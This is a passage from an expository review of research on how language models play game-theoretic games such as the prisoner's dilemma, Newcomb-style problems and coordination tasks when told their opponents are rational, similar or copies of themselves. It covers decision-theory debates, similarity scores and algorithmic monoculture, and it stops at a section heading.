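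The theorem doesn't say how many rounds the process takes or which equilibrium it leads to. In the repeated dilemma with a high enough continuation weight, both permanent cooperation and permanent defection qualify. Kang proves a separate result for players who only predict the next move and respond to it, as in the predict-first prompt. Their play ends up at an equilibrium of the single round, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, a player has to consider how its move will affect later ones. (This doesn't conflict with the small rise in cooperation that Akata and colleagues found, because GPT-4 was free to think beyond the next round after making its prediction.)

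Kang tested these predictions on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small reasoning model, which played against copies of itself in five repeated games. The results matched the theory: predicting one move ahead was enough to reach single-round equilibria, but equilibria that depend on future rounds required the fuller procedure. In the fuller procedure, the model picks the opponent's likely strategy from a short list, and a program then simulates the possible replies and selects the one that earns the most. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do as part of such a system than of how it would play if a developer simply told it that the others are rational.

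### Descriptions that conflict with behaviour

No published experiment seems to tell a model that its opponents are rational and then show it moves that contradict this. The closest evidence concerns reputation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. Before the first round, they told the model that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner.

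The partner then followed one of two strategies. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to encourage the model to cooperate, while ensuring that it earned at least as much as the model. The partner also had a facial expression that reacted to each result. Every description appeared with both strategies, so a partner described as competitive could turn out to be generous.

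The three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, responded mainly to how their partners played. They cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and in 17.7% with extortionate ones. The partner's described reputation had a smaller effect, with 61.9% cooperation when it was cooperative and 41.5% when it was competitive.

That gap of about 20 percentage points could come entirely from the early rounds. If the description completely determined the first four of the 20 moves and had no influence afterwards, the gap would be the same. The last round is better evidence of whether the effect lasted. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected, whatever the description. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner was described as cooperative, but if the partner was described as competitive, its choice depended on the partner's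 facial expressions. So in one of the three models, a sentence from the start of the game still affected play after 19 rounds of generous behaviour.

Gemini 3's caution may be reasonable. A competitive player who thinks ahead has good reason to cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last, so a long record of cooperation does little to disprove the description. The same applies when a model is told that its partner is rational. A rational and selfish partner might cooperate early in a long game but wouldn't cooperate in the last round.

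Among the older models, GPT-4o relied on the description much more than Claude 3.5 did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of reputation on GPT-4o's cooperation was 0.66, nearly as large as the 0.72 for the partner's strategy. For Claude 3.5, the two figures were 0.17 and 0.96. In the middle of a game with a generous partner described as competitive, GPT-4o explained its defection with "Given their competitive nature, I anticipate a possible switch to Blue", where Blue stands for defection. The newer models may do better because they reason before answering, but they also differ in their training and had to explain every decision, which the older models did only in separate runs.

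Models can also fail to respond to their partners when the prompt doesn't describe those partners. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the total reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they lose everything with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

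The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In one set of games, each model played with five scripted partners and was shown their past moves, but was not told they were scripted. If the partners each put in 4 every round, they reach the target of 120 in six rounds without help, so a model that contributes an equal share wastes 20 units. If they always put in 0, the model can't reach the target alone and wastes anything it contributes. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently.

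Some of these contributions are understandable, because partners who put in nothing in the first rounds might still change. But if the model contributes 2 per round and its partners contribute nothing, the pool holds 12 after six rounds, and even the largest possible contributions from everyone in the remaining rounds would bring it only to 108. Two of the five models kept contributing after the outcome was settled one way or the other.

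Wrong beliefs about the incentives don't fully explain this. In games where each model played with copies of itself, the researchers asked which strategy would earn more on average: contributing an equal share and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Several models answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept contributing about the same amount. Adding a line to the prompt stating that only the model's own final payoff mattered had more effect. With this line, most models contributed less in games with no risk of loss, where contributing could not benefit them. Even with it, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk.

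## When a rational opponent is taken to reason as the model does

In the games described so far, a model can use the belief that the other player is rational to predict that player's move, then choose its own. But if two rational players face the same problem, each may expect the other to reach the same conclusion it does, so its prediction of the other's move depends on its own choice.

### From "rational" to "will choose as I do"

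Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality and set it out in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). A superrational player chooses on the assumption that equally rational players in the same position will choose as it does. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the argument runs:

1. Both players are rational, and both know it.
2. The game looks the same from either side.
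3. A problem has only one rational answer, so both players will give it.
4. The result is therefore mutual cooperation, for 3 points each, or mutual defection, for 1 point each.
5. Mutual cooperation pays more, so cooperating is the rational answer.

The sentence "The other player is rational" states only part of step 1. Step 3 is a strong extra assumption, since two rational people with two equally good meeting places can go to different ones. A player who accepts the first four steps can still conclude that both will defect, because defection is dominant and both will notice this. Step 5 works only if a player may treat its own choice as settling what both players choose.

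Superrational players do not always cooperate with certainty. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) notes that people generally cooperate less as the reward for defecting alone grows relative to the reward for mutual cooperation, which fits the paper's symmetry-based solution. Suppose both players must use the same probability of cooperating but make their random draws separately. If a lone defector gets 5 points, the players do best by always cooperating. If a lone defector gets 10, the players do best by each cooperating two thirds of the time, which earns them 3.67 points each on average, compared with 3 if they always cooperate.

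### The causal objection and the evidential reply

Philosophers have mostly debated step 5 using Newcomb's problem. A predictor examines a person and then fills two boxes. The first visibly holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expects the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The person then takes either the second box alone or both. If the predictor is right with probability *R* whatever the person chooses, people who take only the second box get *R* × $1,000,000 on average, and people who take both get (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only the second box therefore yields more on average whenever *R* exceeds 50.05%.

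*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking one. Neal applies the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma and recommends defection, the dominant move. A player may learn something about a similar player from its own choice, but it cannot change the other's move. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause.

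Neal allows one exception, for a predictor that simulates the person's thoughts so accurately that the person can't tell whether they are the simulation. The simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box in this case. The exception doesn't cover a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, because neither copy's move causes the other's.

Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the payoff a player should expect on learning that it has taken them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces its disagreement with causal decision theory to the requirement that the possible states of the world be independent of the player's actions. Causal theory requires causal independence, and evidential theory requires probabilistic independence. The moves of similar players are causally but not probabilistically independent, so an evidential theorist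 can reject the dominance argument, which treats them as probabilistically independent. If the two moves match with probability *m*, cooperating earns 3*m* on average and defecting earns *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*. Cooperation is better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This reply is strongest for identical programs. Two copies of a model that get the same prompt and always return their most likely answer must make the same move, so the outcomes worth 5 and 0 cannot occur. The copies get 1 point each if they follow the causal argument and 3 each if they follow the evidential one. With random sampling, their moves can differ. If each copy independently cooperates with a probability of 70%, their moves match only 58% of the time.

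The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that evidential theory recommends "managing the news", which means acting to get good news instead of to bring about good results. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the theory has this flaw but argue that Newcomb's problem does not reveal it, because other theories also recommend taking one box. Functional decision theory is one of them. It has an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its reasoning procedure wherever that procedure runs. An agent can therefore reject evidential theory and still cooperate with its copy.

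### Models told how similar they are

Agents in practice are rarely exact copies, so how similar they are matters. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied in theory how programs could cooperate if they received a reliable measure of how much they differ. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similarity score from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points.

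Their prompt described the other agent's decision-making as, for example, 70% similar to the model's own, and defined similarity as how alike the two agents' reasoning is on the same strategic problem. It also said that each agent was independently trying to maximize its own points and that both saw the same information. An earlier version said only "you are X% similar to your opponent", which models interpreted in at least three incompatible ways: as a vague resemblance, as the chance that the answers were correlated, or as the chance that both agents drew from the same distribution of answers.

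The researchers tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each model answered ten times per condition, giving a probability for each move. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The table shows the results as the similarity score rose.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
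|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | from 0% to 100%, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | from 0% to 100%, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | from 0% to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% at every score |
| GPT-4o | a mixture of both moves at every score, with a slow rise |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. The exact height of Claude's peak is uncertain because there were ten answers per score, but a fall from 70% to 0% is probably too large to be due to chance.

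Claude's written reasoning suggests why it might defect at the highest similarity scores. In one answer at a score of 80%, it calculated that cooperation would earn 1.6 points and defection 1.4, and cooperated. At 100%, it reasoned that both players would defect because they think identically and defection is dominant for both. GPT-5.4 mini made the same argument at 100%, and its answers generally treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker.

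Another model searched all the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important for every model at every score. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. If the written reasons are accurate, most of these models cooperated to earn more points for themselves.

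Kundu and colleagues also ran five of the models (Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma) through variations on the dilemma and four other games. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot that grows by half before they share it equally. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, once the similarity score reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. The researchers point out that a 50% similarity to each of two players leaves only a 25% chance that both contribute too. But a player benefits from each contribution separately. Contributing costs 1 point and returns 0.5 directly, plus 0.5 for each other player who also contributes. With similarity *b* to both, the expected return is 0.5 + *b*, which exceeds the cost when *b* is above 0.5, the same threshold as in their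 two-player dilemma, so the payoffs don't explain the models' reluctance.

In the stag hunt, most models hunted stag anyway, and the main effect was that low similarity scores made this risky choice less common. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Most models swerved about 90% of the time when the prompt didn't mention similarity, and almost any score raised this towards 100%. But at a score of 0%, Gemma always went straight, and Gemini's rate of swerving fell to 70%. In some answers, the models explained that a completely different player would not make the same move, so going straight was safe.

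In the fifth game, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns its price plus 2 and the other earns that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. Gemma chose the cooperative price of 5 only at a similarity score of 100%, and then about 60% of the time. DeepSeek mostly defected at 100%, although it had always cooperated with a fully similar partner in the prisoner's dilemma.

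### An equilibrium for similar players

Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium to capture this kind of reasoning. All players start with the same strategy, and one player considers switching to a different one. That player assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is an equilibrium if no switch raises the player's expected payoff under this assumption. At *b* = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. At *b* = 1, the players choose the shared strategy with the highest expected payoff.

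With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, we can first consider players who either switch completely or not at all:

- **From mutual cooperation**, staying earns 3. Switching to defection earns 1 if the other follows and 5 if it doesn't, or 5 − 4*b* on average. Staying is at least as good when *b* ≥ 1/2.
- **From mutual defection**, staying earns 1. Switching to cooperation earns 3 if the other follows and 0 if it doesn't, or 3*b* on average. Staying is at least as good when *b* ≤ 1/3.

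So mutual cooperation is stable against a complete switch from a similarity of 0.5, and mutual defection is stable up to one third.

The full definition is stricter, because a player can also consider switching with a small probability. Suppose both players cooperate and one considers defecting with probability 1%. The other would then defect with probability *b* × 1%. Since the players randomize independently, they would almost never defect in the same game. The first player would gain 2 points when it alone defects and lose 3 when the other alone defects, so mutual cooperation is stable only if 3*b* ≥ 2, or *b* ≥ 2/3. By the same reasoning, mutual defection is stable only up to *b* = 1/4. Between these values, each player cooperates with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*), which is two thirds at *b* = 0.5.

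The experiment's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 avoid this complication because both kinds of switch give a threshold of 50% for both cooperation and defection. Gemini, at high reasoning effort, followed this rule closely and changed from defection to cooperation at about 50%. When the researchers raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. GPT-5.4 mini still always defected.

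Most models in the main experiment switched to cooperation at scores above 50%, perhaps because they interpreted the score differently. Models often assumed that a partner who did not follow their reasoning would defect, which puts the threshold at 50% with these payoffs. A few assumed that such a partner would do the opposite of whatever they did. Cooperation then earns 2*b* and defection earns 3 − 2*b*, so the threshold is 75%. Claude's figures of 1.6 and 1.4 at a score of 80% match this assumption.

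Kundu and colleagues present the equilibrium as a description of how models behave. A causal decision theorist would still defect at every similarity score, because similarity does not let one player affect the other's choice. Some games have no such equilibrium, because whichever strategy the players share, a player could gain by switching to another.

### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it predicts how the other agent will play. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models check this by telling them that the score came from one of ten sources. Seven were existing tests of such things as moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, and one was the similarity experiment itself. The other two were meaningless, because an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent and the score was the share of results that matched.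 The prompt described the source and told the model to think hard about how important it was.

The source of the score made little difference to how much the models cooperated. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on matching coin tosses and dice rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized these scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

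Other changes of wording had larger effects. Claude always defected at similarity scores of 90% and 100% when the prompt gave no source for the score, but mostly cooperated at those scores when the prompt named one. When the prompt stated the difference instead of the similarity, so that "70% similar" became "30% different", Claude defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

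If a model cooperates after reading that its partner is rational, it may have inferred that the two reason alike, or the description may only have suggested a connection between them. An experimenter could check by instead telling the model that the two share something irrelevant, such as the same coin toss results. If cooperation rises just as much, the inference about reasoning is not needed to explain the increase.

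Similarity scores measured from models' actual answers can also mislead. When models played the dilemma with these scores, the average payoff was 1.02 with scores from an expert knowledge test and 1.73 with scores from a test of moral choices. (Mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2.) When the models instead judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations on the knowledge test, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff was 1.62. But GPT-5.4 mini defects no matter how high the score is, so a partner that trusts a high score and cooperates gets nothing.

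### Shared reasoning and shared identity

Telling a model that its partner reasons as it does is different from telling it that the partner is the same model. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated the two in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. They told the models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on this expected match in decisions, and models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions matched theirs as with a copy of themselves whose decisions also matched.

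This result alone does not show that the models cooperated out of self-interest. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that when two partners are equally useful to cooperate with, a model's equal treatment of them does not show whether it also cares about them equally. Choosing the partner's move by coin flip could help test this. A superrational player would then have no reason to cooperate, while a player who cared about its partner's points still would.

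A model's name may matter mainly because of what it implies about reasoning. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that telling models they were playing themselves in a repeated public goods game raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others. The models seldom mentioned playing themselves in their written reasoning, though some noted that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities. (Telling agents that they face a copy can also help in coordination tasks, where matching is itself the goal.)

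Agents can also infer similarity from play. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on foundation models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. These agents saw records of earlier play, either with each other or separately against the same scripted players.

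The explanation builds on an earlier paper by the same group, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). A "decoupled" agent has beliefs about the world around it and treats its own choice as separate. An "embedded" agent has beliefs about a world that includes its own way of choosing, so its leaning towards cooperation is evidence about how similar agents will choose. Both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best response to them. When each is paired with an identical partner, the decoupled agent still defects, while the embedded agent cooperates.

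For example, suppose an agent starts with a 20% belief that its partner chooses exactly as it does. Each has played five rounds against the same scripted player, and their moves matched in every round. A partner of a different kind would match by chance in half the rounds, so each match doubles the odds. After five matches, the odds have risen from 1:4 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent now expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, whether it assumes that a different kind of partner would always cooperate or always defect. But if the five moves were so obvious that any sensible player would have made them, the matches are almost no evidence that the partner chooses as the agent does.

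In this account, equally rational agents can reach an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. In Kang's theorem about repeated play, by contrast, agents come close to a Nash equilibrium because they learn about the other player without treating their own deliberation as evidence.

Similar models may also work together more easily without any such inference. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared how 23 open-weight models represent the same texts internally, then had all 276 possible pairs play together, including each model with a copy of itself. Pairs with more similar representations did better at cooperative games. In a game where one model had to guess its partner's secret word from a one-word hint, the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. Similarity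 in the models' early layers predicted success best, which suggests that the benefit comes largely from understanding words in the same way.

### What models favour in decision theory

Whether a model acts on similarity should depend partly on which decision theory it follows. According to Epoch AI, DTBench, a set of questions by Oesterheld and others, has 407 questions with correct answers about how decision theories work and a separate section, without correct answers, on the model's own attitudes. According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld's group found that more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, and Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

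Models generally take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, reports that every model it tested did so. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* added the smoking lesion problem, in which a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Simple versions of evidential theory recommend not smoking, because wanting to smoke is a sign of the condition, while causal and functional theory recommend smoking. The models took one box and chose to smoke, a combination that fits functional theory better than either of the others. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named functional decision theory as the one they favour in 100 out of 100 answers.

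These stated preferences predict play in the prisoner's dilemma poorly. The June 2025 post mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a twin less often than they took one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have the same structure. This may be because models know that people who discuss Newcomb's problem often defend taking one box, while textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma recommend defection.

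Training can also change a model's preferences. The post on Kimi describes training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas between twins with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. Kimi was one of the six models that had cooperated fully at high similarity scores, and further training of this kind might make it less willing to do so.

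### One instruction, opposite effects

A model told "The other player is rational" may take this to mean that the other will choose the dominant move, defection, and so defect too. Another model may take it to mean that the other will reason as it does. That model cooperates if it also treats its own choice as evidence of the other's and considers the two players similar enough. The instruction doesn't include a similarity score, so the model has to estimate how similar they are. A vague suggestion of similarity might be enough for Gemini, Grok and Qwen, which sometimes cooperated without seeing a score. GPT-5.4 mini would probably defect under either interpretation. Claude Haiku 4.5 used both lines of reasoning at the same similarity score, 80%.

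The instruction's effect also depends on how often a model cooperates without it. Models that always defect can only move towards cooperation, while a model that often cooperates, like Claude Opus 4.6, can move further towards defection.

Za and colleagues found that model families responded in opposite ways to identical "rationality" instructions. This is the most direct evidence that the effect can go either way. But it doesn't isolate the effect of telling a model that the other players are rational, because a "rationality" instruction can also tell the model to be rational itself.

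A developer who gives the same sentence to two different models could therefore make them act less alike. If the sentence leads one to cooperate and the other to defect, the first gets 0 points and the second gets 5.

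## Whether agents that model each other choose alike

Giving several agents the same sentence can also lead them to make identical choices, and agents often choose alike even without it. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decisions are alike because similar systems made them.

Identical choices can have three causes:

- *The models are alike to begin with.* Two copies asked to name a city may both say Tokyo, simply because that is their likeliest answer.
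- *The agents reason towards a common answer.* Each considers what the other will choose, and both settle on a city that stands out, such as Paris.
- *The agents share a premise.* A developer tells two agents in a guessing game that the others are rational, and both lower their guesses. Neither was trying to match the other.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) call similarity between agents "primary" monoculture when it arises without any incentive, and "strategic" monoculture when agents become more or less alike because they are rewarded for it. An experimenter can separate the two by adding and removing a reward for matching. An experimenter could isolate the effect of a shared premise by comparing pairs in which neither, one or both agents are told that the other player is rational. No published study seems to have done this.

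### When matching helps and when it hurts

Making the same choice helps people who want to meet and companies whose products have to work together. Sellers may also gain from settling on the same high price, though their customers lose. Identical choices cause problems when too many drivers take the same road or several decision-makers make the same mistake.

Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the harm of shared mistakes with two firms that use AI agents to screen the same applicants. Half of the applicants are highly productive, and each firm hires a quarter of the pool. An agent can study either the CVs or the application letters, which are equally informative. If both agents study the CVs, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one studies the letters instead, the share rises to 73%, because a good applicant with an unimpressive CV gets a second chance.

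Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish two ways errors can spread through a group of agents. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. Replacing some of the models would help with monoculture collapse, but might not stop agents from deferring to one another.

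How often two copies of a model agree depends on how widely the model spreads its answers. If it gives its answers with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, two independent copies agree with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … . For example, if a model splits its answers 50%, 30% and 20% among three cities, two copies agree 38% of the time. Copies of a model that always gives the same answer always agree, which guarantees success in games that reward matching and failure in games that reward differing.

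Any player that can choose at random should find it easier to differ from its opponent than to match it. A player who picks one of the 12 months at random differs from any opponent 11 times out of 12.

### Naming cities, colours and numbers

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models and 301 people in the United States 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour, a disease or a positive number. One version accepted any valid answer, one rewarded players for giving the same answer as another player, and one rewarded them for giving a different answer. The people could win a $1 bonus, while the models only read that there was a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times in each version. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

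| Players | Any valid answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Much of the resemblance between copies appears without any incentive. The copies respond to incentives, but they succeed at differing (73%) only about as often as at matching (72%), even though differing is much easier. People succeed at differing 96% of the time.

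Some answers show clear signs of reasoning towards a common choice. When the models could choose any positive number, they most often chose 7 and 42, and only 5.8% of answers were 1. When the aim was to match, 79% were 1. People used different cues. When the aim was to match on a month, they most often chose November, perhaps because they took the survey on 24 November, whereas the models most often chose January.

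The comparison between versions is flawed because only the prompts with a reward told the models to "think thoroughly". When the researchers later added this line to the version without a reward and reran it on 14 of the models, matching between copies fell from 57% to 45%. The reward for matching therefore had a larger effect than the rise from 58% to 72% suggests, and part of the fall to 27% when differing was rewarded probably came from thinking longer.

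This may also explain why three models matched their copies less often when matching was rewarded. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its copy in 89% of cases when any answer would do and in 79% when it was trying to match. Its most likely answer was already an excellent one for matching, and further thought sometimes led it to a different one. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the incentives. It matched its copy in 92% or 93% of cases in every version, so it nearly always lost when differing was rewarded. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in that version, matching their copies in only 11% and 12% of cases.

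The models' written reasoning changed more than their choices did. Another model labelled the main strategy in each explanation. When the game rewarded matching, the share of explanations in which the models looked for an answer the other player would also choose rose by 68 percentage points, but matching rose by only 14. When the game rewarded differing, the share in which they looked for obscure answers also rose by 68 points, and matching fell by 31. Two agents looking for an unusual answer can easily choose the same one. Even when the game rewarded differing and allowed any positive number, the models chose 7 in 15% of answers.

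### Telling a model that it faces a copy

The prompts in the main experiment call the other player "another LLM". In a further test, Ballestero and colleagues changed only this phrase, to "another person, who is using an identical copy of you". This raised matching between copies by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. Both changes are small improvements, and with standard errors of 0.5 points, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

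The models' explanations clearly reflected the new information. Among those that mentioned the other player's identity, the most common description changed from another language model to a copy. When differing was rewarded, the models wrote about 36% more sentences of reasoning and discussed random choice more often. A third wording, "another person", also changed the stated beliefs. It had no reliable effect when matching was rewarded, but when differing was rewarded it raised matching by 1.2 points, which made the models slightly less successful.

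This study is among the most direct evidence on how telling models that the other player is rational affects their play. The researchers kept the game and the models the same, changed only the description of the other player, and looked at both beliefs and choices. Both players in a pair read the same description, so the test also shows what happens when a developer gives one description to a whole group.

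It is still not a test of the instruction, because being a copy is different from being rational. The comparison prompt also already said that the other player was a language model, so the models could expect some resemblance in either case. And as in other games with several equilibria, knowing that the other player is rational doesn't tell a model which answer to give. A rationality instruction should therefore have no effect here if a model takes it literally, and even a careful experiment that found none would say little about guessing games or dilemmas. (The small averages could also hide larger effects in opposite directions in individual models.)

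A similar sentence had a much larger effect in another game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner, Bob, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. She can also turn a light on or off as a signal without losing points, but neither setting has a preset meaning.

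As Alice, GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that Bob was an identical instance of itself, this fell to about 5%, and the rest of the time it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so his guess is worth 0 points on average. Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if the light had a natural meaning that a copy would share, although their own choices show no consistent meaning. Overestimating a copy does little harm in the naming game, where the obvious answer is still a good one, but here it leads the agent to give up a safe 5 points.

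One explanation in this study mentions rationality directly. Gemini 3 Pro, playing as Alice with GPT-5.2 as Bob, wrote that the light's meaning was arbitrary but that "if I am an AI playing with another AI or a rational player", both would probably aim for the 10 points. Gemini used the light to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. This is a single example, but it shows how believing that a partner is rational can make a risky plan look safe without making the partner's response more predictable.

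A shared premise worked better when it told agents what to do. When Hayler and colleagues gave different models the same written principles for coordinating with unknown partners, the pairs consistently chose the safe 5 points.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. They scored each pair's joint payoff from −1 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best), with 0 for an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Models generally scored above 0 in games where copies gain by matching. But in a game where copies gain by choosing different moves, three Gemma models scored below −0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in that game, which is surprising because two copies that draw independently from the same probabilities cannot do better than 0. The researchers describe the copies as having no cue for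 taking different roles, but they queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models may have used these numbers. Because the researchers told every model that it faced a copy, the study can't show how much this information mattered.

### Thinking about the others in a larger group

Agents in a group can also come to choose alike through experience. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups of agents using choice probabilities measured from language models. Agents met in random pairs, chose one of two words, and scored points if their choices matched. They remembered their recent meetings, and nearly every group eventually settled on one word. GPT-4o had no clear initial preference between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as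 the groups grew. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this effect. Agreement is still a success for agents that need a common vocabulary, even if nobody chose the word in advance.

In other tasks, a group succeeds only if its members behave differently from one another. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had ten copies of GPT-4.1 each choose a number from 0 to 50, aiming for a sum equal to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's numbers and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 123, the sum is too low when all ten choose 12 (120) and too high when all ten choose 13 (130). Agents that always choose alike can alternate between these two sums forever, because reaching 123 requires some to choose higher numbers than others.

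Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first explained the game and told every agent to start with the midpoint of the possible range, which by itself pushes the agents towards the same number. The second added a different persona for each agent, with a name, job and personality. The third kept the personas and told agents to think through what the others might guess, consider their roles, and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

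The last prompt produced a division of roles. To measure this, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each agent's number, then tested whether some agents in a group consistently chose higher numbers than others or changed their numbers at a different rate. More groups showed such differences with personas than with the plain prompt, and still more did when agents also thought about the others. He also measured how well the current numbers of any three agents predicted the group's next error. These predictions were better than chance only with the last prompt. Riedl interprets this as a sign that the agents had become better aligned on the shared goal as well as more distinct.

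But GPT-4.1 groups did not find the target significantly more often with either of the longer prompts. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table gives the percentage of groups with measurable differences between agents, followed by the percentage that found the target.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 / 11 | 92 / 14 | 80 / 5.5 |
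| Llama 3.1 70B | 68 / 53 | 77 / 59 | 86 / 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64 / 60 | 77 / 75 | 86 / 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 89 / 51 | 94 / 71 | 97 / 58 |

In the three larger models, thinking about the others made differences between agents more common, but it didn't clearly improve results compared with personas alone. Qwen3's success rate fell from 71% to 58%, although with 100 groups per prompt this could be chance. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles about how the others had changed their numbers, so Riedl had to add a line telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

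The result also doesn't show that thinking about others is enough to make agents take different roles. The prompt explicitly asked for complementary choices, and every agent that got it also had a persona. Telling agents only that the others are rational would give them no reason to choose higher or lower than the rest.

### Competing for a limited resource

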